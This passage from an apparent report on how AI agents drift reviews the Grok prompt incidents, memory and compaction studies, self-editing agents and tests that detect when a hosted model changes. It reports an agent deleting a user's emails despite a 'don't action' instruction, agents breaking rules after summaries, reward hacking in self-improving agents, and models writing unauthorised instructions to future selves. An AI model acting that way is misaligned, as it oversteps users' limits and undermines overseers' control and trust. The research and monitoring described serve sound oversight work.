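Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's account, in which an update to code upstream of the chatbot unexpectedly reactivated deprecated instructions. The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was live for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok, among other things, to reply "just like a human" and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too. xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by running experiments with parts of the instructions removed, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt.

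xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, later told members of Congress that the posts came from this "unintended update" and not from the underlying model, in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. xAI's published account mentions no bypass in July, so the update seems to have gone in by the ordinary route for code. Whether anyone reviewed it, and for what, remains unclear. The members of Congress had wanted to know. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks the company had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process for its update of 4 July.

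Blocking unreviewed edits to the prompt would have stopped the change in May. In July the same block would have helped only if a reviewer had worked out which instructions the new code would place in the model's input. Those instructions had been in use before, and somebody may well have approved them then. They resemble the old purchasing policy in the shared folder, which was once valid and which the software could still reach.

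All of these explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a single employee or a stray update. The prompt is also only part of the configuration. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation in April tests, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or adjustments on the servers, but the tests cannot show which of these occurred.

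Grok's errors were public because strangers read its answers and, in February, could read its prompt as well. By contrast, if someone in accounts adds a bad line to the invoice agent's instructions, vendors are best placed to notice, and an overpaid vendor may not complain.

### Why staff go round the process

Many staff bypass the process without deciding to, because they don't see the edit as a change to the agent, or they see it as an improvement nobody could object to, as the xAI employee apparently did in February. Others know the rule but find it too burdensome to follow. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* lists overly heavy processes as a common mistake, because teams bypass them for urgent changes and create an informal process with no governance or audit trail. It gives no figures on how often this happens.

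In the carriage example, the clerk has an incentive to bypass the change process. Suppose the agent sends the clerk 30 needless queries a week because some vendors write "carriage" where the orders say "freight", and each query takes four minutes. The change board meets every two weeks, so a request waits a week on average, and the form takes an hour. Following the process would take the clerk about three hours, including two spent on queries during the wait, while fixing the problem directly would take two minutes. If the edit is bad, the company pays charges that nobody agreed to, and the error may not show for months. If the clerk makes the edit, it helps at once, and the next one is easier to justify.

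AWS proposes sorting changes by technical scope and business impact, and letting a small rewording with no business impact through quickly. This would remove much of the temptation to bypass the change process. But somebody must judge the impact before the change goes live, and the length of an edit is a poor guide to it. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code was one addition to a system prompt, and xAI blamed three short instructions for Grok's behaviour in July. "Treat carriage as freight" looks like a rewording, but it changes which charges the company pays without querying them.

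### When only the world changes

An agent can also start to fail when nobody has changed any part of it. Commentators cite a case that CNBC reported in early 2026 and the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV summarised. A drinks maker introduced new holiday labels, which its AI system did not recognise. The system treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with several hundred thousand surplus cans.

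The story's only source is John Bruggeman, the security chief of the IT services firm CBTS, and the summary neither names the drinks maker nor explains how he knew of the case. It is also unclear whether the system was an agent in the sense used here, since software that reads labels and triggers production need not contain a language model. The story is a useful illustration of the mechanism but weak evidence of how often such failures happen or what they cost.

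In the earlier notation, the labels changed *q*, the mix of cases the system meets, but not the configuration *c*. The invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the purchasing department starts ordering paper by the pallet while vendors still bill by the box. The agent now has to match an invoice for 40 boxes with an order for one pallet, a kind of match that was not in its trial. The order is part of the case, not the configuration, because it affects only one invoice.

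Reviewing changes to the agent would not have caught either problem, because the agent had not changed. The drinks maker's staff had presumably approved the labels well before any can reached the production line, and the purchasing department knows when it changes its units. AWS recommends that companies keep a map of which agents depend on which business processes, so that an agent's owner receives a notice when a process changes. This works only if the people who alter a process know that it is on the map, and they may not think of a new label design as a change to a process.

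## How does an agent change itself through memory and summaries?

The invoice agent changes its own configuration as it works by storing notes for later sessions and through compaction, which replaces the history of a long session with a summary. The notes can record a passing remark as a lasting instruction, and the summary can leave out an instruction that was meant to stay in force.

### How a remark becomes a standing instruction

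On 12 May the warehouse scanner breaks, and a clerk tells the agent: "The scanner is down today, so pay Halden Paper without the delivery record." In a typical design, the following happens:

1. A model reads the conversation, often at the end of the session, and writes down what may be useful later: "Halden Paper: pay without delivery record."
2. The memory software stores the note. It may shorten the note or merge it with older ones, and it usually turns it into a vector, as retrieval software does with the policy documents that staff upload.
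3. On 2 June Halden Paper sends another invoice. The software compares the new task with the stored notes and picks the closest, which include this one because it contains the vendor's name.
4. The harness places the note in the model's input.

In June, the agent's input mentions neither the scanner nor a date. Step 1 dropped the word "today" and the reason for the exception, and no later step can restore them. The agent may now pay Halden for paper that never arrived, based on an approval that a clerk gave only once.

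*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports this loss in three widely used memory packages. The packages often removed the circumstances in which a user had expressed a preference and stored the preference as a general directive. They then retrieved notes because their wording resembled the task, even when the notes were irrelevant to it. Some products skip step 3 and put every note into every session, including notes that don't resemble the task.

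### Preferences that leak into tool calls

A note can also affect unrelated work. Dabas and colleagues use the term memory-induced tool drift for cases where private preferences in an agent's memory change the settings it chooses when it calls a tool for a professional task. Their 105 scenarios cover seven fields, from healthcare to marketing, and five traits: impatience, thrift, a preference for simplicity, tolerance of risk, and a dislike of asking for approval.

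Eight models worked through the scenarios under three conditions. In one, the agent had no memories of the user's habits. In another, it had five or six neutral memories from the user's private life. In the third, it had five or six memories, also private, that displayed the trait. One scenario asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system for a user who likes to skim novels. One pair of runs came out like this:

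| Setting | Values, worst to best | Without memories | With biased memories | Worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | quick, standard, comprehensive | comprehensive | quick | Yes |
| Duplicate detection | basic, fuzzy, deep | deep | fuzzy | Yes |
| Snapshot for undoing the merge | no, yes | yes | yes | No |

The degradation rate is the share of important settings that come out worse than they did without memories:

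*r* = |*D*| / |*P*\*|

*P*\* is the set of settings that matter for the task, and *D* contains those that got worse. Here the rate *r* is 2/3. Under a fixed scoring rule, any step down counts as one and any improvement counts as zero. Dabas and colleagues averaged the rate over five runs per condition and then over scenarios. They define drift as the rate with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones, which removes any effect of merely having memories.

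With biased memories, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The drift persisted when the memories passed through the three memory packages instead of going straight into the input.

These figures come from scenarios selected to produce as much drift as possible. One model drafted each scenario, GPT-5.2 attempted it, and a judge model scored the drift from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The drafting model then revised the scenario to increase the drift, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of four versions. First drafts averaged 1.86, between no drift and minimal drift, while fourth versions averaged 3.88. The benchmark measures how far irrelevant memories can push an agent in a worst case. Dabas and colleagues do not estimate how often such drift occurs in ordinary use.

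Memories that repeated the tool's own words, such as "quick", caused part of the effect. When each scenario used memories written for a different one, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept only 41%.

Real tools have similar settings. Dabas and colleagues had a language model scan 6,062 tools on 288 Model Context Protocol servers, and it flagged 608 (10%) as open to drift. One flagged tool creates projects on the code-hosting site GitLab and lets the agent choose whether a project is private or public. To check the scanner, the researchers drew 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools at random and tried to induce drift in each, again revising the memories for maximal effect. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those rates held for the whole set, about 840 tools would be open to drift, including some 330 that the scanner had not flagged. Three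 successes are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that the scanner can miss tools that are open to drift.

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly, lowering GPT-5.4's rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory in the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it discarded 39% of the relevant memories and kept about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

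If the invoice agent's payment tool let the model choose how thoroughly to check a vendor's bank details, the agent's memory could weaken those checks. For example, if the agent keeps one memory for the whole department, a clerk who often mentions that she hates waiting could lead it to run quicker, less thorough checks on everybody's invoices. The company can prevent this by setting the level of checking in the tool's code, where the model can't change it.

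### What compaction removes

Compaction happens within a session, when the history nears the model's input limit. The harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from that summary. The system message normally stays in place, but anything else remains only if the summary includes it.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost hundreds of emails, which she attributes to compaction. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the resulting summary left out the instruction. The agent kept deleting emails until she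 ran to the computer and stopped it.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files and might have missed one. The agent later claimed to remember the rule, but that doesn't settle whether her explanation is right, because her question had just restated the rule.

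#### Three studies, three sizes of effect

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) of the Beijing Institute of Technology tested the mechanism in controlled simulations. Each session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work and ended with a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine rules were company policies that a model could not guess, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The other four were norms that many models follow unprompted, such as not deleting a production database. A program checked the agent's final tool call, so deciding whether it had broken the rule required no judgement.

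Seven models ran each task three times under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, 189 of them with plain compaction. No model broke the rule when it was in view. The models broke it in 30% of episodes after a single compaction, and in 47% when they were given no rule. The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Compaction raised the rate by 50 percentage points for company policies but by only 6 for general norms, which the models would mostly have followed anyway.

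Chen also separated the loss of the rule from other effects of a long session. GLM-5.1 followed the rule throughout a long, uncompacted history. When given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when the rule was restored to the same summary, the rate fell to zero. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator whose harness uses a different model for summaries therefore has to monitor both models.

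*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested whether compaction does any harm when the summary keeps the rules. Five models worked on four kinds of task, including one in which the agent could place a binding order with a vendor without the required approval. No agent overstepped its authority when it had the full history or a summary that kept the rules, but 87% did when the summary left the rules out.

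The researchers omitted the rule by design, so the 87% shows what happens after a rule is lost, not how often summaries lose one. The four tasks also had the highest rates of the ten the team tried, which averaged 62%. In six other kinds of task, agents that could see the rule still took an available unauthorised action in 9% of runs.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 recorded sessions between programmers and a coding agent. The study extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a language model judged that the summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A description of the product can often be recovered from the agent's files, whereas an instruction like "don't touch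 the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

Losing an instruction made less difference here. When an instruction became relevant again, the agent broke it in 7 of 24 cases (29%) if the summary had lost it, and in 26 of 137 (19%) if the summary had kept it. A gap this large would arise by chance fairly often (p = 0.28), and Salle and colleagues do not claim that losing instructions causes violations. In their own tests on a programming benchmark, most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before the first compaction, so no summary could have caused them.

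#### What reconciles them

The three results fit together once the harm is broken into steps. A summary has to drop the rule, the rule has to become relevant again, and the agent has to break it more often than it would have with the rule in view:

extra violations = P(dropped) × P(relevant again) × [P(broken | dropped) − P(broken | kept)]

| Study | Dropped | Relevant again | Broken if dropped | Broken if kept | Extra violations per rule |
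|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 78% | always, by design | 40% | 0% | 31% |
| Ying and colleagues | always, by design | always, by design | 87% | 0% | 87% |
| Salle and colleagues | 19% | 50% | 29% | 19% | about 1% |

Chen's row uses 81 compaction episodes in which a panel of model judges checked whether the rule was still there. The laboratory studies were designed so that the rule mattered at the end, and they used actions that agents tend to take when nothing forbids them. Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries. With looser limits, up to 300 words, more rules survived and violations fell to 7%. All of these conditions are milder in programmers' sessions, where agents also often broke rules that were still in view, so compaction could add fewer violations.

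The 1% is a rough figure because it rests on 24 cases. With so few, the true rate of broken rules after a drop could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The 1% is also per instruction, and the sessions contained about six instructions each, so even that rate would mean one extra violation in roughly every 17 compactions.

The invoice agent resembles the coding sessions in some ways and the experiments in others. The harness sends the agent's permanent rules again on every call, so compaction should not affect them. It does not resend an instruction that a clerk gives during a session in this way, so compaction could remove it. If she writes "hold everything from Halden until the credit note arrives" and the agent then works through 80 more invoices, the rule applies each time a Halden invoice appears. If compaction has removed the rule by then, the agent will pay any Halden invoice that matches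 its order, as it does by default.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest protection is to put a rule where the harness does not summarise it. In tests with three models, Chen placed the same company rules in different parts of the input and then compacted the history. Rules in the system message held completely. Violations rose by 50 points when the rules came from the user, 45 when they came from a memory entry, and 33 when they came from a tool's output.

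The result for memory entries qualifies the common advice to save important rules in a memory file. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into MEMORY.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps its lasting notes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes that file as a safeguard because its contents effectively survive compaction. That is true if the harness loads the file again after each summary. If it loads the file only when the session begins, the note is part of the history and the summary can drop it.

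Chen proposes pinning rules that arrive in the middle of a session. The harness copies each rule into a separate store and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Pinning brought violations back to 0% in all seven models, and a pinned rule took up only about 47 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text length). It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule sat in the ordinary history.

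Pinning works only if something first identifies the rule. Chen notes that the rule must be a sentence the harness can quote, which excludes anything a user only implies. Even a summarising prompt that asked for lasting constraints would not have found them reliably in the coding sessions. Salle and colleagues used such a prompt in their benchmark tests, and the first summary still dropped about one of the task's three rules on average.

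Pinning can also preserve instructions that should expire. If the harness had pinned "pay Halden Paper without the delivery record", the exception would have survived every compaction until somebody removed it. A pinned rule needs an end date for the same reason the old purchasing policy in the shared folder needed one.

A limit outside the model does not depend on any of this. When Ying and colleagues removed the rules but gave the agent no way to carry out the forbidden action, none of 300 runs ended in a violation. The payment system applies this kind of limit when it refuses any payment of $5,000 or more.

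### Agents that edit their own prompts and skills

Yue's agent apologised and, without being asked to alter its files, wrote itself a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval before any bulk operation. The rule was sensible, but the agent could have written a bad one in the same way.

Some agents are designed to change themselves. After a task, the harness has a model review the log and improve a prompt, a workflow or a skill, which is a saved procedure that the agent loads for matching tasks. Unlike an instruction given in a conversation, the new text carries over to later sessions, where it appears alongside the text that the operator wrote.

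The invoice agent might have a skill containing the sentence "Query any freight charge that the order does not mention." Over a month it raises 20 such queries, and clerks approve 19 of the charges. Those approvals make most of the queries look unnecessary, so the agent changes the sentence to "Query freight charges above $400." But the twentieth query had caught a $300 charge that the company did not owe. The agent will now let similar charges through, and the drop in queries will look like an improvement.

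A system that does well on the signal it receives but badly on what the signal was meant to measure is usually said to be *reward hacking*. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports reward hacking in agents that learn from their own experience, and finds that such agents can also lose safety behaviour their makers had trained into them. The study follows changes to an agent's model (which may train on its own output), memory, tools and workflow. Even adding a harmless-looking workflow step that combines several answers into one could increase the share of unsafe results.

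The paper suggests that agents rely on past experience in memory without examining it critically, though this remains a hypothesis. A countermeasure helped but did not restore the agents' earlier level of safety. The paper also recommends, but did not test, automated checks for tools that agents create and reuse. The evidence on lost safety behaviour comes mainly from this one study, which shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how often it occurs in commercial agents. Operators can also test a change an agent makes to itself before the agent keeps it, which relates to the question of approval.

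An agent can complete a task correctly and still draw the wrong lesson from it. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that worked on GitLab and saved a lesson after each task. One task asked for the projects with more than 100 stars (users' marks of approval) to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the right answer was "N/A". The program that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent later retrieved this lesson for three similar tasks and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although qualifying projects existed.

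A later version of the program had no access to the answers and ignored lucky successes. It stored a procedure instead: open the project list, sort by stars and check the numbers. The agent then solved the same three tasks in all eight attempts. Two things changed between the versions, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. The earlier bad lesson came from a correct answer, so a person who reviews only the agent's failures could miss a lesson like it.

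Agents can also write instructions to themselves in summaries. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would continue their work from.

### Copying earlier work

An agent that stores records of finished tasks can change its behaviour without writing any rule. Many memory systems retrieve the record of a similar task and give it to the model as an example, which the model tends to imitate. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this experience-following. It helps when the example is good, but if the example contains a mistake, the agent may repeat the mistake and store the result as another example.

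To measure the harm, the researchers compared two versions of a driving agent's memory. In one, the agent stored what it had done. In the other, they replaced each stored record with the correct one and kept everything else the same. The agent with its own records did worse from the start, whichever rule it used to decide what to store.

A simple model shows what this would look like in the invoice agent. Say that with probability *k* the agent copies its previous decision for the same vendor, and otherwise decides afresh and errs with probability *e*. The error rate *E* after *t* invoices then follows

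*E*(*t* + 1) = *k* × *E*(*t*) + (1 − *k*) × *e*

If the first decision was also a fresh one, the rate stays at *e*, so copying adds no errors on average but groups them together. With *k* = 80% and *e* = 1%, a mistake lasts for about five invoices from the same vendor before a fresh decision ends it. The accountant's monthly sample would show the same average error rate as before, while a single vendor might receive five wrong payments in a row. If the stored records were always correct, the rate would fall to (1 − *k*) × *e*, or 0.2%, an advantage the driving agent lost by learning from its own mistakes.

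Real memories are messier, partly because a mistake can spread into new notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes old errors that affect what the agent does from those it then writes into new memories. Cleanup has to cover both. Deleting the note "Halden Paper: pay without delivery record" removes the instruction, but if the agent has since stored six Halden payments as examples, each still shows payment without a delivery record.

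How long an error lasts in memory depends on the kind of error and the model. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in the memories of two small models. In one, wrong preferences lasted longest, largely because they stayed in memory. In the other, wrong plans lasted longest, partly because they changed the questions that followed. Two small models are too few to establish which kind of error an operator should look for first.

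A correct record can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models a task after an earlier one whose lessons no longer applied. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a record of the earlier task that the researchers had written, including a step that checked the result, succeeded 88% of the time. These agents copied the checking step, and 84% of them read back what they had just saved, compared with 30% of agents that had done the earlier task themselves. When the handwritten record lacked the check, the success rate was 58%.

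The invoice agent could run into this whenever a supplier changes a tool. If the vendor look-up starts listing a vendor's newest bank account first instead of its main one, the agent's stored examples will still show it taking the first account. A new agent without such examples might read the tool's revised description and choose correctly.

Many tests of agent memory use histories that researchers wrote. *Experience Rot* estimates that such a history, if it includes a check, would reveal only about a fifth of the loss caused by agents' own outdated experience. The invoice agent's March trial had a similar gap because the agent processed the 200 invoices before it had any memories of its own.

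## How can an operator tell that an agent has changed?

An operator can read much of an agent's configuration directly. If the invented company keeps a dated copy of the invoice agent's instructions, tool descriptions, policy folder and notes, a short program can compare today's copy with the one from March and list every difference. The company cannot inspect the model or the servers that run it directly, so it can only send requests and examine the answers, which differ from run to run even if the supplier has changed nothing.

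An operator can use those answers for two kinds of check. An *identity test* checks whether the model behind the service is still the same, and a *behaviour test* checks whether the agent still does its work acceptably. An agent can pass either one and fail the other. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 did not affect the models in Anthropic's API, so an identity test on the API would have passed every day while the invoice agent overpaid Halden Paper. The opposite can happen when a supplier changes its machines. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity test that raised an alarm in December 2025 about Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, but a customer's agent may well have worked as before.

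### Is the model still the same?

#### Log-probability tracking

Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. They reveal far more about the model than the chosen token does, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to monitor a service as follows:

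1. Every hour, a program sends the service the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and stores the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. For each token, it averages the log probability over one set of 24 responses and over the next 24.
3. It averages the absolute differences between the two sets over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |average before − average after|

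4. It raises an alarm if *S* is above 1 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

An *S* of 1 means the probabilities have moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The program has to compare averages because the log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. They fluctuate because a server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and successive requests may go to different chips.

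The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one supplier) for more than four months. They ran about 375,000 hourly checks in total, equivalent to about 43 years of checking a single endpoint. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, those checks would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms, which explains the strict threshold.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. The changes remain suspected because no supplier confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from a new server.

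Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, return log probabilities. A supplier can also make the checks harder, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

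#### Border-input tracking (B3IT)

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes in services that return only text. It relies on "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

The method works because a low temperature magnifies small differences between tokens' scores. A model gives each token a score *z*, and at temperature *T* the probability of a token is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). Suppose a small change to the model puts one of two tied tokens ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to give either token now gives the same one almost every time. If one token is clearly ahead to begin with, a low temperature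 hides a small change, because the model gives that token both before and after.

The procedure has two stages:

1. To set up, a program sends many very short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. It keeps prompts whose first token varies, then sends each of these 50 times to record how often each token appears.
2. To check for a change, it sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the first tokens with the record.

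The limited precision of computer arithmetic and fluctuations on busy servers produce many exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. The theory does not explain why many services behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at one just above it, a difference that Chauvin calls a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

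In a live test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. No error message would have alerted customers who had not read the changelog. Two other changes, to copies of a DeepSeek model at other suppliers, may be related to a similar replacement that Together AI had announced six days earlier.

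Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. Neither rate applies to all services. The endpoints in the live test were mostly cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and each had to have at least one border input. An operator that pays for a pinned version of a leading model may see fewer changes.

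#### False alarms with three samples

Three samples per prompt are very few. Take a prompt with two exactly tied tokens, both of which appeared among the 50 reference answers. If the model has not changed, the chance that all three new answers are nevertheless the same token is

2 × (½)³ = 25%

An operator that raised an alarm whenever a known token failed to appear would get a false alarm on one day in four. If it applied this rule separately to each of five prompts, it would get at least one false alarm on about 76% of days.

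Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead calculate how far each prompt's token shares have moved from the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the results across prompts. A tied prompt that gives only one token scores 0.5. The average of five such prompts reaches 0.5 by chance only if each of the five gives only one token on the same day, which happens about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). They also count a change only if the average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

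The persistence rule can miss short-lived changes. It would have discarded the Grok update of July 2025, which was live for only 16 hours. The small number of requests also makes it easy to miss faults that affect only some customers' requests. When Anthropic's routing fault began, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A daily check of 15 requests would have included at least one affected request on only about 11% of days.

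#### Comparing whole answers

Other identity tests compare longer answers. In model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced, the operator collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the service. The reference can be a copy of the model's published weights or answers saved from the same service at an earlier date. A program scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

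distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them is close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the program shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

Gao and colleagues used this test to compare 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers. One of them, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is another company's model. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, and that the company had no knowledge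 of the research before publication.

A supplier that recognises test prompts could answer them with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. The operator runs its own copy of the model, generates many answers to the same prompt, and scores every answer, including the service's, by how unlikely its words are according to that copy. It then finds where the service's answer ranks among its own. If the two models are the same, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many prompts the ranks spread out evenly. A cluster of ranks at one end indicates a different model.

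Leshin and colleagues run a service called Stability Monitor, which sends a model a fixed set of prompts every few hours and compares the first tokens of its answers with those from an earlier set. It needs neither a copy of the model nor prompts tailored to it. The service accumulates evidence across checks and declares a change when that evidence is strong enough. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower-precision weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

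| Test | What the operator needs | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | A service that returns log probabilities | 1 an hour, for one token |
| B3IT | A temperature at or near zero and a visible first token | 15 per check, for one token each |
| Model equality testing | Reference answers, from the weights or saved earlier | About 250 per check, for 50 tokens each |
| Rank-based test | Its own running copy of the model | 1 per prompt, for a short answer |
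| Stability Monitor | An earlier set of answers from the same service | 800 per check, for a few tokens each |

The invented company cannot use the rank-based test because it cannot run its own copy of Claude. B3IT will lose most of its sensitivity once the company moves to Claude 4.7 or a later model, because these models accept only the default temperature. The company could still save several hundred answers while it trusts the agent and compare later answers with them, but it has to save the first set before anything changes.

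### Does the agent still behave acceptably?

An identity test gives little indication of how much a change matters, so an operator that wants to know about errors has to measure them directly. Gao and colleagues took pairs of model versions and compared the distance between the two versions with the difference in their scores on a set of programming problems. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs gave very different answers but had similar scores, often because both versions got nearly everything wrong in different ways.

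#### A held-back set of tasks

The most direct way is to keep a set of tasks with known answers and run the agent on them at regular intervals. The company could set aside several hundred past invoices, have an accountant record the correct decision for each, and keep these invoices out of the agent's instructions, examples and notes. Each test has to run on a copy of the agent's memory that the company then deletes. Otherwise the agent may store lessons about the test invoices and do better on the next test because of them. A stand-in for the payment tool records each payment without making it.

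Tests should otherwise match live use. Marginlab, a firm that monitors Claude Code with programming tasks, tries to run the program as a developer would. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a heavy layer of test software around the program can hide a decline or create a false one.

The number of tasks depends on the size of the change that the operator wants to detect. Suppose the invoice agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the company wants to know if this rises to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 of the normal distribution, and the number of runs for each version is

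*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the company needs about 590 runs of the old version and 590 of the new one. The 200 invoices in its March trial were too few. With 200 runs of each version, the company would notice the rise only about 37% of the time, even though the agent would make two and a half times as many errors. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 runs per version.

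The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. In the earlier example, the Claude Code bug raised the error rate from 1% to 11% on invoices with a long wait, but only to 1.5% across all invoices. Detecting that smaller rise would take about 7,700 runs per version. If the company tested only invoices with a long wait, around a hundred would be enough, but someone would first have to suspect that waiting makes a difference.

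Automatic graders can also pass work that a person would reject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that software maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Human judgement is imperfect too, as the maintainers accepted only 68% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. For invoices, a grader that compares only amounts would pass a payment of the right amount to the wrong bank account.

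#### Testing every day

A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable. If the company repeats it with fresh runs every day for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The company should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate a few and find nothing will probably stop investigating. The company could lower the daily chance of a false alarm to 5% divided by 30, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5%. But it would need about 1,180 runs per version instead of 590 to keep the same chance of detecting a real rise.

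Behavioural shift auditing avoids this problem by carrying the evidence over from one day to the next. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each round goes like this:

1. The old and the new version answer the same prompt.
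2. A scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1 for the behaviour of interest.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier rounds, converts each rating *b* into a stake φ(*b*).
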